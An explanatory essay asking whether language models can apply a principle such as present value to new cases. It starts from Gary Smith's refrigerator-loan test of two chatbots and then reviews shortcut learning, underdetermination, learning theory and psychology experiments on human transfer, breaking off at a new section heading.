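# Whether language models can apply a learned principle to new situations, and why narrow training may not transfer

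## The refrigerator loan, and what it means to learn a principle

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Programmers don't set the weights by hand; a training procedure adjusts them over many examples until the output comes closer to what the developers want. People now ask models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude about money, health and law.

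Few people doubt that language models do well on questions much like the ones in their training; the dispute is about how well they do on other questions. A principle is a rule that gives the right answer across a whole class of cases, including cases never seen in training. For example, a person who understands present value (what a series of future payments is worth today) can use it on a loan, a pension or a lottery prize. A case-specific answer is tied to the surface features of the examples it came from, and fails when those features change. Critics of language models hold that training on examples can produce only case-specific answers.

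### Two loans for a refrigerator

Gary Smith, an emeritus professor of economics at Pomona College, made the critics' case with a small example in October 2025. His article, *Intelligence Demands More than Pressing a Lever to Obtain Water*, appeared on Mind Matters, a news and opinion site about natural and artificial intelligence. An AI researcher had sent him a paper that likened training language models to conditioning a rat to press a lever for water. Smith replied by asking whether he should borrow $1,200 for a refrigerator with a one-year loan at 12% interest or a twenty-year loan at 1%.

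He had given this problem to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Sonnet 4.5 got the monthly payments roughly right, while GPT-5 was far off. Both then added up the payments on each loan and compared the totals, as if a dollar due in twenty years were as much of a burden to the borrower as a dollar due next month.

The researcher suspected that the problem was the question, which left out the payment structure and the compounding and so forced the models to make assumptions. The researcher asked Smith to try a clearer prompt. Smith found this reaction telling, but he rewrote the prompt. Loan 1 now had 12 equal monthly payments at a 12% annual rate, and Loan 2 had 240 equal monthly payments at 1%.

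The models' arithmetic improved, but their advice did not. Sonnet 4.5 recommended the one-year loan to anyone who could afford $106.62 a month, called the low rate on the other loan deceptive, and noted that the refrigerator would break down long before the payments stopped. GPT-5 calculated interest of $79.44 on the short loan and $124.80 on the long one, and called the short loan the best financial choice. It criticized the long loan because it "drags on for 20 years", which made Smith laugh out loud. He would have written that the long loan postpones the payments, which is what attracts a borrower to it.

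### What the loans cost

To compare payments at different dates, one marks each of them down according to how far off it is. The discount rate is the yearly rate of that markdown, usually what the money could earn in the meantime. If savings earn 5% a year, then $100 due in a year costs $95.24 today, because $95.24 in the bank now grows to $100 by then. For payments A₁, A₂ and so on up to Aₙ, and a discount rate of i per period, the present value is

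PV = A₁/(1 + i) + A₂/(1 + i)² + … + Aₙ/(1 + i)ⁿ

When every payment is the same amount A, the sum shortens to

PV = A × [1 − (1 + i)⁻ⁿ] / i

Applying present value models to a refrigerator loan is ordinary. *Loan Analysis*, a chapter of a free university textbook, applies them to loans with equal payments at equal intervals, which it describes as the most common type of loan.

The same formula gives the monthly payment, A, when PV is the $1,200 borrowed and i is the loan's own monthly rate. For the first loan, i is 0.01 and n is 12, so the payment is $106.62 a month and the total is about $1,279. For the second, i is 0.01/12 and n is 240, so the payment is $5.52 a month and the total is about $1,325. GPT-5's two interest figures match these payments to the cent, so its calculation in the second round was correct.

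At a discount rate of 5% a year, or 0.05/12 a month, the bracketed part of the formula divided by i is 11.68 for twelve payments and 151.53 for 240. The present values are $1,245 and $836, so the loan that both models recommended costs about $409 more in today's money.

| Discount rate (yearly) | Present value, 1 year at 12% | Present value, 20 years at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1,279 | $1,325 |
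| 0.37% | $1,277 | $1,277 |
| 1% | $1,273 | $1,200 |
| 5% | $1,245 | $836 |
| 12% | $1,200 | $501 |

A borrower can check this with a savings account. Suppose she takes the twenty-year loan and, for the first year, saves the $101.10 a month that would have gone to the other loan. At 5% interest, the account holds about $1,241 after twelve months. About $811 of that is enough to cover all 228 remaining payments, which leaves $430.

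The table also shows why Smith thinks the question hardly needs mathematics. Discounting a loan at its own interest rate always gives the sum borrowed. So for anyone whose money earns between 1% and 12%, the long loan costs less than $1,200 and the short one costs more. The short loan is cheaper only when the discount rate falls below about 0.37%.

Adding up the payments, as the models did, amounts to discounting at 0%. This works for comparing two loans of the same size and length, each with equal payments, because the one with the lower total also has the lower present value at every discount rate. Comparing totals is therefore a shortcut, meaning a rule that gives right answers on the usual examples for reasons that do not hold elsewhere. It stops being reliable when the two loans run for different lengths of time.

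The researcher's objection was therefore partly right. A vaguer prompt did produce worse arithmetic, at least from GPT-5, and even the clarified prompt omits what the borrower could earn on the money, which the answer depends on. But almost any realistic figure gives the same ranking, and a competent adviser would have stated an assumption and continued. Some borrowers just want to be out of debt, and the short loan may be sensible for them. GPT-5 was wrong, however, to call it the best *financial* choice.

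### How developers train a model

Smith's argument depends on what training does, and training happens in stages. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict text from a vast corpus. All later training is called post-training. The base model is the model before whatever further training is under discussion. One post-training method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Another is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

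The Harvard Gazette introduces RL through the psychologist B.F. Skinner, whose laboratory rats got a treat for pressing a lever after a light came on and soon learned to press it as soon as the light appeared. The comparison is reasonable for RL but poor for pre-training, where nobody scores the model's advice and the material includes whatever explanations of mortgages and annuities people have written. A model could in principle learn present value from that material, long before any trainer rewards it for a good answer about a loan.

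A model can also draw on things outside its weights. In-context learning is the use of information or examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights. Chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer, and it made a large difference for older models. In *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave a range of models mock exams for the Chartered Financial Analyst program, a three-level professional qualification in finance. Telling GPT-4 to think step by step raised its score from 73.3% to 80.9% on Level I and from 55.7% to 69.9% on Level II. The instruction contains no finance, so the extra marks must have come from knowledge that GPT-4 already had but did not use without the instruction.

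### Smith's argument, premise by premise

Smith moves from two bad answers to a general claim about learning. Laid out, the argument runs:

- Smith learned the logic of present values once, and he can apply it to all sorts of questions.
- Human trainers improve a model by rewarding good answers, and the reward ties each good answer to the question that earned it.
- So a model that trainers have corrected on one loan will fail on variants, and it "would have to be trained for each question individually".

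The premise about Smith himself is really about people in general, and psychologists can test it by teaching a principle in one setting and watching whether anyone uses it in another. People do this less reliably than Smith assumes. To explain his own answer, he cites the logic of present values, but he adds that he knows from experience that a twenty-year loan at 1% is irresistible. In Mind Matters' *What Kind of a “PhD-level Expert” Is ChatGPT 5.0?*, he used a car loan with the same structure and wrote that ordinary people know this without any mathematics. Perhaps they do, but then they are recognising a familiar kind of bargain. A person can do that without having the principle, so a right answer from a human is no better proof of understanding than one from a machine.

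Smith's argument depends mostly on the premise about reward, and he offers little support for it beyond the contrast with his own education. Earlier in 2025, in Mind Matters' *LLMs Still Cannot be Trusted for Financial Advice*, he and two students had objected that post-training cannot anticipate every question a user might ask. That is surely true, but it is equally true of a finance course, and a student who learns a rule from the examples can still apply it to new questions. Gaps in the training would prevent this only if learning proceeds question by question, which is the point in dispute. The evidence that could settle it comes from theory about which rules a finite set of examples can single out, from small models whose entire training data the experimenters know, and from inspection of networks for signs of a general procedure or memorised cases.

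Smith's deeper reason for pessimism is that language models do not know how words relate to the real world. This might explain why a model fails to account for what a twenty-year delay means to a borrower, but it doesn't by itself show that a correction on one loan would apply only to that loan.

Smith's conclusion is a prediction that he did not test. He put a question to two finished products and reports one answer from each product to each wording, but he never trained a model on the refrigerator loan and then changed the loan. He claims that training on specific loans won't prepare a model for "subtle variations in the loans", and then, more broadly, that it won't prepare one for the full range of questions that call for present value. The narrower claim is much bolder, because a single model that handles new loans after training on old ones would refute it. Tests that alter familiar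 questions, post-training experiments that measure what else improves, and the results of frontier systems on new problems all bear on one claim or the other.

### Having it, using it, and teaching it

In going from the bad answers to the prediction, Smith also assumes, without saying so, that if the models neglected present value, they do not have the principle. This treats three questions as one, though they can have different answers. Does the model have the principle? Does it use the principle when nobody has mentioned it? And can further narrow training teach the model the principle, or extend its use to cases where the model didn't apply it before?

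The evidence that these two models have learned the principle of present value is fairly good. The February 2026 edition of *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) asked 16 models to choose on a user's behalf between $100 now and a larger sum later. One version stated the yearly interest rate that the user wanted the choice to respect, so the models had to apply present value to a single payment. The rates ranged from 1% to 20% and the delays from a month to five years. The sums were just above and just below the break-even point, where a rough guess would often be wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an accuracy of 0.99 and GPT-5 had 1.00.

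The exam results support the same conclusion, though less strongly. GPT-5 scored 96.1% on Level I and 94.3% on Level II when Patel and colleagues asked it for answers directly. But the questions are multiple choice, and only 22% of those on Level I involve a calculation. Some questions or their answers may also have been in the training data, although the experimenters used recent exam papers partly to reduce this risk. Still, fixed income, which consists largely of discounting, makes up 12% of their Level I questions and nearly 14% of Level II, so a model with no understanding of present value would not get these marks.

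Spontaneous transfer means using a known principle without being told that it applies, which is what Smith's question called for. Fish and colleagues also ran their choices with no interest rate in the prompt. They ran each choice 20 times, reversing the order of the options in half of the runs, and then calculated the single rate that best fitted each model's choices. The rate was 6.8% a year for Sonnet 4.5 and 4.9% for GPT-5, and the fit was close, with consistency scores of 0.91 and 0.98 out of 1. So GPT-5 behaved as if it discounted future money at about 5% a year when choosing between a sum now and a sum later, but at 0% when the question was about a refrigerator. At 4.9%, the loan it recommended costs about $400 more than the one it rejected.

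Other models do worse even on the plain version. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) describes a similar set of choices between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones. Anyone who discounts future rewards should be more willing to wait as the premium for waiting rises, and less willing as the delay lengthens. Most of the models, including several that reason at length before answering, did not show this pattern. A model can also name the principle and still misuse it. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that a small model invoked the "time value of money" and then cited inflation as a concern over a delay of seven days. A model's unprompted behavior seems to depend a good deal on the model and on how the question is worded.

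A hint can change a model's answer. David Stein, who hosts the investing podcast Money for the Rest of Us, pasted Smith's criticism of the car loan answer into his own chat with ChatGPT 5, which then calculated present values and reversed its advice. This was only one conversation, and chatbots tend to defer to users who quote an expert. But deference alone doesn't produce a present value calculation, and the hint didn't change the model's weights.

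Smith's two models, then, had probably learned the principle but did not use it. That is a defect in a financial adviser, because a user who doesn't know to ask about the time value of money gets no benefit from a model that could have explained it. But it is not the defect Smith diagnosed. He used evidence about the second question, whether a model applies a principle unprompted, to draw a conclusion about the third, what training can do.

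### How far a lesson might carry

Suppose trainers correct a model on the refrigerator loan until it picks the twenty-year loan every time. How much they have taught it depends on how it handles new cases, and some of these cases resemble the refrigerator loan much more than others.

A problem with new numbers might offer a choice between borrowing $3,000 at 9% over two years and at 2% over fifteen. A problem with a new object might use the loan to pay a dentist. Hardly anyone would be impressed if a model solved either, but the narrow form of Smith's prediction is that models will fail on problems about this far from their training examples.

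If the loans have unequal terms, one lender might ask for a single payment of $1,500 in five years, while the other asks for twelve payments of $106.62. The short formula for equal payments no longer covers both offers, so a model that has memorised it must use the longer sum instead. At 5%, the single payment costs about $1,169 in today's money and the twelve payments cost about $1,245, so the offer with the later payment is again cheaper.

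In a choice between a lump sum and an annuity (a fixed payment every year), the person receives money instead of paying it, so the higher present value is better. Suppose a lottery winner can have $600,000 today or $40,000 at the end of each year for twenty years. The yearly payments add up to $800,000, but at 5% they are worth only about $498,000 today. A model that has learned to prefer whatever takes longest will wrongly choose the annuity.

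The last case is a financial decision that isn't labelled as one and mentions no loan or interest rate. A school can buy a $70,000 roof that lasts forty years, or a $40,000 roof that it must replace at the same price after twenty. The durable roof looks $10,000 cheaper, but at 5% interest the two short-lived roofs cost about $55,000 in today's money.

Psychologists call it near transfer when someone applies what they have learned to problems that closely resemble the original ones, and far transfer when the problems share only their underlying structure. Applying the lesson of the refrigerator loan to the dentist's bill is near transfer, while applying it to the school roof is far transfer. Machine learning researchers make a related distinction between in-distribution questions, which come from the same source as the training examples, and out-of-distribution questions, which differ from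 them in some systematic way. The second label means little unless that difference is specified. The lottery prize is out-of-distribution for a model that has practised only on loans, but similar questions are probably common in its pre-training corpus, since textbooks often use lottery prizes as examples. The model might therefore answer correctly without using anything it learned from the refrigerator loan.

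A correct answer on the refrigerator loan doesn't show which rule a model has learned. The model could have learned to take the lower interest rate, to take the longer loan, or to discount every payment and compare the sums. All three rules give the same answer on the loan that Smith chose.

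## Why examples alone do not settle which rule is learned

A longer list of loans would not necessarily show the trainers which rule the model has learned. Suppose they write thousands of comparisons, each between two loans for the same sum and with the same time to repay. They mark the loan with the smaller present value at 5% as the right answer. A model that picks the loan with the smaller total repayment will get every comparison right.

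In such a pair, the loan with the lower interest rate has a smaller monthly payment. Its total and present value are also smaller, because each is the payment times a number that is the same for both loans. The table lists three such pairs, all for $1,200, followed by Smith's refrigerator loans.

| The two loans | Total paid | Present value at 5% | Loan with smaller total | Loan with smaller present value |
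|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year at 12%, or 1 year at 6% | $1,279 or $1,239 | $1,245 or $1,206 | 6% | 6% |
| 3 years at 10%, or 3 years at 4% | $1,394 or $1,275 | $1,292 or $1,182 | 4% | 4% |
| 5 years at 9%, or 5 years at 7% | $1,495 or $1,426 | $1,320 or $1,259 | 7% | 7% |
| 1 year at 12%, or 20 years at 1% | $1,279 or $1,325 | $1,245 or $836 | 1 year at 12% | 20 years at 1% |

The term changes from one training pair to the next, but the two terms within each pair still match, so this variety doesn't help tell the rules apart. A single pair like Smith's would distinguish them, but both rules would fit even a million more pairs like the first three.

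If the trainers add Smith's pair, they rule out comparing totals, but not picking the lower interest rate or the smaller monthly payment, since both of those rules also lead to the twenty-year loan. A choice between a one-year loan at 2% and a twenty-year loan at 3% would reveal the interest-rate rule, because the loan with the higher rate has the lower present value ($1,008 against $1,181). A choice between a one-year and a twenty-year loan, both at 12%, would reveal the monthly-payment rule, because the loan with the smaller payments has the higher present value ($2,002 against $1,245).

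Well-chosen examples can therefore rule out many rival rules, but never all of them. For example, a model could compare present values for loans up to $5,000 and totals for anything larger. If no training loan exceeds $5,000, this odd rule also fits every example.

### Grue and quus

Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits more than one hypothesis and those hypotheses make different predictions about unseen cases. Nelson Goodman gave the best-known example in the 1950s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* describes a gemologist who has examined many emeralds before some time t and found all of them green. Goodman defined "grue" to cover anything that is either green and examined before t, or blue and not examined before t. Every emerald the gemologist has examined is therefore both green and grue. These observations support "all emeralds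 are grue" exactly as well as "all emeralds are green", but the grue hypothesis predicts that the next emerald examined after t will be blue.

Goodman argued that "grue" seems contrived, because its definition includes a date, only to people who start from a language with words like "green". Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if examined before t, otherwise green) would need a date to define "green". He proposed that people favour "green" because they have used it in so many past predictions, and he called this property entrenchment. On this account, when hypotheses fit the observed emeralds equally well, people choose between them based on their own history of predictions.

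Saul Kripke's 1982 version is closer to the loan example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes a person who has never added numbers as large as 57 and calculates that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person always meant "quus", an operation that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. All the person's earlier sums fit both operations. Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein* quotes Kripke's explanation that he had given himself "only a finite number of examples". The loan rule with a cutoff at $5,000 has the same form as quus.

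Kripke's puzzle goes further than the trainers' problem. His sceptic grants complete knowledge of the person's past and mind, and still finds no fact that makes "plus" mean addition. The trainers don't have to solve that puzzle, because they want to know what the model will recommend on a $6,000 loan, and they can find out by giving it that case.

### Shortcuts and the test that misses them

The rules that cause trouble in practice are ordinary ones that happen to fit the training data, rather than artificial ones like grue. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collected cases of this, mostly from the image-recognition networks of the 2010s, and popularised the term "shortcut" for such rules. One network recognised cows well on grass but badly on beaches. Another detected pneumonia in X-ray scans partly by identifying the hospital, for instance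 from a metal token on the scan, and did much worse on scans from new hospitals.

They also trained a small network, as a toy example, to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars in the training pictures were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the experimenters moved the shapes around, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned the locations. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training pictures, since the moons were smaller.

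The usual check on a trained model could not have revealed this. Developers test the model on a random part of the data held back from training, which shows whether it has merely memorised its training examples. But the held-back part contains the same coincidences as the rest of the data. If the loan trainers held back a fifth of their equal-term pairs, a model that compares totals would score 100% on them.

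### A bound on error in new cases

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out how much a good record on one kind of question guarantees about another kind. They call the origin of the training examples the source domain and the origin of the new cases the target domain. Let H be the class of rules that the learner could end up with, and h any rule in it. Then

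εₜ(h) ≤ εₛ(h) + ½D + λ

- εₛ(h) and εₜ(h) are the shares of source cases and target cases that h gets wrong.
- D measures how far the domains differ in ways that matter to the learner. For any two rules in H, find how often they disagree in the source domain and how often in the target domain, and take the gap. D is twice the largest such gap.
- λ is the combined error, source plus target, of the best single rule in H. If λ is large, no rule does well in both domains, and training on the source is unlikely to produce a good rule for the target.

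Now suppose the source is equal-term pairs and the target is pairs like Smith's, on which comparing totals and comparing present values always give different answers. Comparing present values is right everywhere, so λ is 0 if H contains that rule. Both rules have a source error of 0. They agree on every source pair and disagree on every target pair, so the gap is 1 and D is 2. The bound is therefore 0 + 1 + 0 = 1, which allows any error rate on the target.

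The same bound applies to a rule that gets every target case wrong and a rule that gets every one right, because the only term on the right-hand side that depends on the rule h is its source error, which is the same for both. The bound is an upper limit on target error, so a high value means that the training record does not guarantee good performance, though the model may still do perfectly well.

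Nor is the bound much use for forecasting a real model's error. Researchers have to estimate D from samples, and with m unlabelled cases from each domain this adds a fourth term:

4 × √[(2v log(2m) + log(2/δ))/m]

Here v is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how rich a class of rules is, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. For a simple class with v = 10, 10,000 cases from each domain and δ = 0.05, this term alone is about 0.57, which is higher than the 0.5 error rate of a coin toss. Large neural networks can represent much richer classes of rules.

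### What the no-free-lunch theorems imply

Some readers have drawn a much more pessimistic conclusion from the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with an example about oatmeal. On each of three mornings, someone predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the mornings before. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible methods of prediction. Every method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. Averaged over the eight histories, each method is wrong half the time, so expecting tomorrow to resemble today is no better than expecting the opposite.

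The argument's weak point is that its average counts all eight histories equally. This assumes that earlier mornings carry no information about later ones, and if that were true, nobody could learn anything. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that Wolpert never justified this assumption. Wolpert did not claim that all methods perform equally well in practice. According to *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), a method's performance depends on how well its built-in assumptions match the problems it is used on.

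A weaker claim holds without the average. For any method that draws conclusions from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another method does well. Each such method therefore needs an inductive bias, meaning a tendency to arrive at some of the rules that fit the data and not others.

None of this is a problem for a model learning about loans, because the right answers follow a short formula and are nothing like random labels. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real data generally have a great deal of structure, which neural networks tend to be good at finding. They also distinguish what the theorems show, that every learner has some problems it cannot learn well, from the question of whether a model that has learned one problem well then fails on cases unlike its training examples. Smith raised the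 second question.

### Which fitting rule a model learns

A preference for simplicity is one inductive bias. Goldblum and colleagues measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. They found that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, strongly favoured simpler sequences of numbers, and that larger versions did so more. Untrained language models with random weights had the same tendency.

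A bias towards simplicity helps rule out rules like quus. A program that discounts every loan is shorter than one that discounts loans up to $5,000 and adds up totals above that. But a program that only adds up totals is shorter still, so the bias probably favours this shortcut when the loans in each pair have equal terms. It starts to favour present value only when the training data include enough pairs with unequal terms that a model comparing totals would need a long list of exceptions.

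How easily a feature is learned also matters, and can outweigh how accurately it predicts the answer. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, generated data with two features that each partly predicted the right answer. One was right 90% of the time. The other was right 85% of the time, but its signal was made 64 times as strong. Networks relied on the stronger signal more than an ideal classifier would. Linear models had little of this bias, but a single layer of nonlinear units was enough to create it, and deeper networks had more. These were small classifiers, so the numbers don't carry over to language models. Still, a loan offer's total is probably easier to extract than its present value, and a model could come to rely on the total for that reason alone.

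In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, the type of network behind current chatbots, on strings of a's followed by an equal number of b's. Such strings obey two rules: the numbers match, and no a comes after a b. The researchers then gave the network openings like "abaa", which break the second rule and never occur in training, and checked whether it would still make the numbers match. It did so 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 runs, whereas untrained networks never did. Two other models, given extra training to encourage or discourage this behaviour, had the same error on ordinary test strings but differed widely on the strange openings. Since ordinary test error could not account for the 43.7%, Reizinger and colleagues attribute it to inductive bias. Still, a model that had fully separated the two rules would have scored close to 100%.

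*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) notes that pre-trained networks can have entirely different inductive biases from networks trained from scratch. This is a little like Goodman's entrenchment. A base model that has read thousands of explanations of discounting may need little further training to apply it to loans, while a network with random weights would have to learn the whole procedure. The same few hundred loan examples could therefore teach the two networks different rules.

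### Do people have the same problem?

People also learn from examples that fit more than one rule. A finance student who has only compared loans of equal length has no more evidence than the model against the rule of choosing the loan with the smaller total. Geirhos and colleagues give examples of shortcuts in animals and people. Rats that seemed to navigate a maze by colour were smelling the paint, and students who learn a chapter by rote can do well on multiple-choice exams. If learning from a finite set of examples proved that a learner has no principle, it would prove the same of human students.

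One reply is that students also get explanations. A teacher can tell them to discount every payment by its date, which settles the case of unequal terms before they meet one. Kripke's sceptic would answer that a student can misread an instruction as easily as the original examples. That is unlikely in a classroom, because students already share most of the teacher's assumptions and won't consider far-fetched readings. But then the explanation works because the student has a suitable inductive bias. Language models get explanations too, during pre-training. The reply does apply to post-training that consists only of loan questions and correct choices, but a student would also struggle with that.

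Another reply is that people meet varied examples. Variety does help networks. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) describes a result by Kawata and colleagues on transformers that retrieve information from earlier in a sequence. Networks trained on low-diversity data learned to rely on position, which failed on new kinds of sequence, while those trained on high-diversity data learned to search by content, which carried over. The theory predicts a sharp switch between the two outcomes. But the variety has to be of the right kind, as the three loan terms in the table show. Geirhos and colleagues warn that simply making a dataset much bigger doesn't remove its shortcuts.

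The critics' better argument is that models have worse inductive biases than people. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* treats the trillions of words that language models need as evidence that they lack human-like biases. If so, a model might need more example loans than a student does, or more carefully chosen ones, to learn to discount. A model that never learns to discount is possible in theory, but identifying one requires testing trained models on loans for which the rival rules give different answers.

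## Experiments on how people carry a principle to new problems

Smith assumes that a person who has learned a principle can apply it widely. Psychologists have studied for more than a century whether people can do this, and at first they concluded that people mostly cannot.

### Practice at judging areas

Woodworth and Thorndike (1901), in *The influence of improvement in one mental function*, tested six people before and after practice at simple tasks. In one task, people judged the areas of rectangles by eye and learned the true area after each guess. After one to two thousand guesses they were much more accurate, but all except one had improved less on other shapes than on shapes like those they had practised with.

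People seemed to learn even neighbouring sizes separately. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for an area of 41 and only 3.1 for an area of 42. With ten guesses at each size, a gap like that could occasionally occur by chance. But four of the six sets of guesses that Woodworth and Thorndike examined had far more large gaps than chance would produce.

Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice on one task improves performance on another only where the two share identical elements. They pictured the mind as a machine that makes particular reactions to particular situations. Smith holds roughly the same view of language models.

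Judging areas by eye involves very little to understand, though, so the experiment is a weak test of whether people can apply a principle. The one person who was an exception had discovered a constant error in the practice guesses and made a habit of correcting for it, which helped with every shape. One case proves little, but it suggests that people may transfer a lesson they can put into words more widely than a skill they can't explain.

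### The tumour and the fortress

In *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), Gick and Holyoak tested whether people can carry a principle to a new problem, using a puzzle from the psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor has a patient with a stomach tumour and cannot operate. A ray strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in its way, and a weaker ray would harm neither. One good solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they do damage only where they meet.

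Some students first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but they are mined, and a large army would set off the mines. The general divides his army into small groups, sends each down a different road, and has them all reach the fortress at once.

The table collects results from four of the experiments. The percentages include students who gave an incomplete version of the solution.

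| What students did before the tumour problem | Told that it might help? | Found the converging rays |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 8% of 50 |
| Read the fortress story, and could look back at it | Yes | 76% of 47 |
| Read a parade story with the same solution | Yes | 49% of 45 |
| Thought of dividing the army themselves | Yes | 41% of 22 |
| Memorised the fortress story and two unrelated ones | Yes | 92% of 12 |
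| Memorised the fortress story and two unrelated ones | No | 20% of 15 |
| Memorised only the fortress story | No | 41% of 17 |

Students who had memorised three stories did far better when told that one of the stories might help, even without being told which one or how. Three students succeeded without this hint, but two of them gave incomplete solutions and reported that they hadn't thought of using the stories, so perhaps only one student in 15 noticed the connection.

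The students without a hint did not use the fortress solution, even though they had learned it minutes earlier and still remembered it. Gick and Holyoak divided the story into 43 small statements, and students in both groups recalled about 33 of them on average. When other students memorised only the fortress story, 41% solved the problem unprompted and another 35% solved it after getting the hint.

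These groups were small, but Bauernschmidt repeated the comparison in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and also found that students did significantly better with a hint. A more serious objection is that the experimenters had disguised the reading as a memory test, so the students had no reason to expect it to be useful. Finance students know that their course is supposed to help with money, but nobody reminds them of it when a shop offers them a refrigerator on credit.

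Even with the hint, the parade story helped far fewer students than the earlier story did. In the parade story, a dictator wants a parade that the whole country can see and hear, and the general again sends small groups down all the roads. The two stories describe his solution in almost the same words, and independent raters judged them about equally likely to suggest the converging rays. Students seem to have relied on a resemblance between the general's problem and the ray problem, as well as on the solution itself.

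Students also carried over bad ideas. Of those who had to solve the general's problem themselves, 24 proposed sending the troops down one road in successive groups. Ten of these students later suggested spreading the ray treatment over time, compared with 3 of the other 21. Spreading out the treatment would not help the patient, because the rays would still affect the tumour and the healthy tissue equally. The lottery winner who has learned from loans to prefer whatever takes longest would make the same sort of mistake.

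### Comparing two examples

A reader of one fortress story can't easily tell whether its lesson is about armies, roads, or converging forces. The loan trainers had the same problem. One remedy is a second example that shares the principle but differs in other details.

According to Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009), Gick and Holyoak (1983) found that comparing two analogous examples can help people extract a schema, a general description of the problem and its solution. The schema can then help them with a new problem that has the same structure. Gentner and colleagues call comparison during learning the best-established way to promote this kind of transfer.

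Comparing examples helps people apply a principle to new problems. Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson (2003), in *Learning and Transfer*, taught negotiation strategies to novices through written cases. Novices who compared two cases did markedly better than those who studied the same two cases separately. Knowing which examples a learner has seen is therefore not enough to predict what they will learn from them.

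Without such help, people tend to draw on examples that look like the problem they are solving. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) note that beginners in statistics and programming often use one example problem as a guide to another, but much less often when the two come from different fields and look different.

### From algebra to physics, but rarely back

School subjects are a better comparison for present value than the tumour and fortress problems, because students learn them with formulas and weeks of practice. In *Interdomain Transfer Between Isomorphic Topics in Algebra and Physics*, Bassok and Holyoak (1989) chose two topics that use the same mathematics but that teachers rarely connect.

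The algebra topic was arithmetic progressions, which are sequences that rise by the same amount at each step. The sum of n terms is

S = n × (first term + last term) / 2

Suppose a mechanic needs nine metal rods, each longer than the last by the same amount. The shortest is 6 feet and the longest 10 feet, so the total length is 9 × (6 + 10) / 2, or 72 feet. The same calculation applies to the physics topic, which was motion with constant acceleration. A jet that travels 25 metres in its first second and 375 metres in its eighth covers 8 × (25 + 375) / 2, or 1,600 metres.

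Twelve able ninth-graders in Pittsburgh took part in the first experiment. Six studied a chapter on arithmetic progressions and six a chapter on acceleration, until they could solve all the test problems. The next day they attempted three problems from the other topic. The experimenters presented the problems as a pretest for a new chapter and said nothing about a connection between the two topics.

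All six algebra students used their new method on the physics problems, in 13 of 18 attempts, but only one of the six physics students used hers on the algebra problems, in 2 of 18 attempts. The algebra students treated the physics problems like the ones they had already studied. The physics student had to work out the connection by treating a tree's growth as acceleration, and she had doubts: "But maybe it isn't, we don't have a proof that it is."

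Motion problems are not inherently hard to generalise from. In a second experiment, 22 university students learned the algebraic equations and then practised on problems about only one subject, which was money (such as a bank teller's yearly raise), numbers of people, or moving objects. Students who had practised on money or people used the equations in 75% of their attempts at motion problems. Those who had practised on motion used them in 85% of their attempts at the other problems. The results include only the students who attended every session, out of a class of 89, so they may overstate how well the average student would do. Still, the group was not mathematically gifted, since the course was for people who had failed a placement test.

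The narrow set of examples did not prevent transfer in this case. Bassok and Holyoak argue that years of word problems had already taught the students to ignore the story. This learned habit is an inductive bias. The physics chapter had the opposite effect because it tied the equations to speeds, distances and units, which readers took to be part of the conditions for using the equations.

A third experiment supports this account. Students learned the algebra and then read different introductions before the physics problems. Those who read a short paragraph, or five pages about science in general, used the algebra in 59% of their attempts, compared with 35% for those who read five pages about the concepts of motion. The pages about motion made speed and acceleration seem important, which led some students to overlook a formula they had learned earlier in the session, even though those pages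 contained no rival method.

The same may be true of discounting. One course could teach it as a way to compare any payments at any dates, and another as a step in calculating mortgages. Students from the two courses might do equally well on a mortgage exam but do differently on the school roof problem.

People can also use a method in a new setting without understanding how it applies there. One physics problem described a train moving at 30 metres per second at the beginning of its third second and gaining 5 metres per second every second, and asked for its speed at the end of the ninth second. One algebra student used the formula for the seventh term and got 60. The correct answer is 65, because the train accelerates for seven seconds and the student's formula included only six increases. Bassok and Holyoak treated miscounted terms as calculation slips, so they could still mark such an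 answer correct.

### Teaching the rule itself

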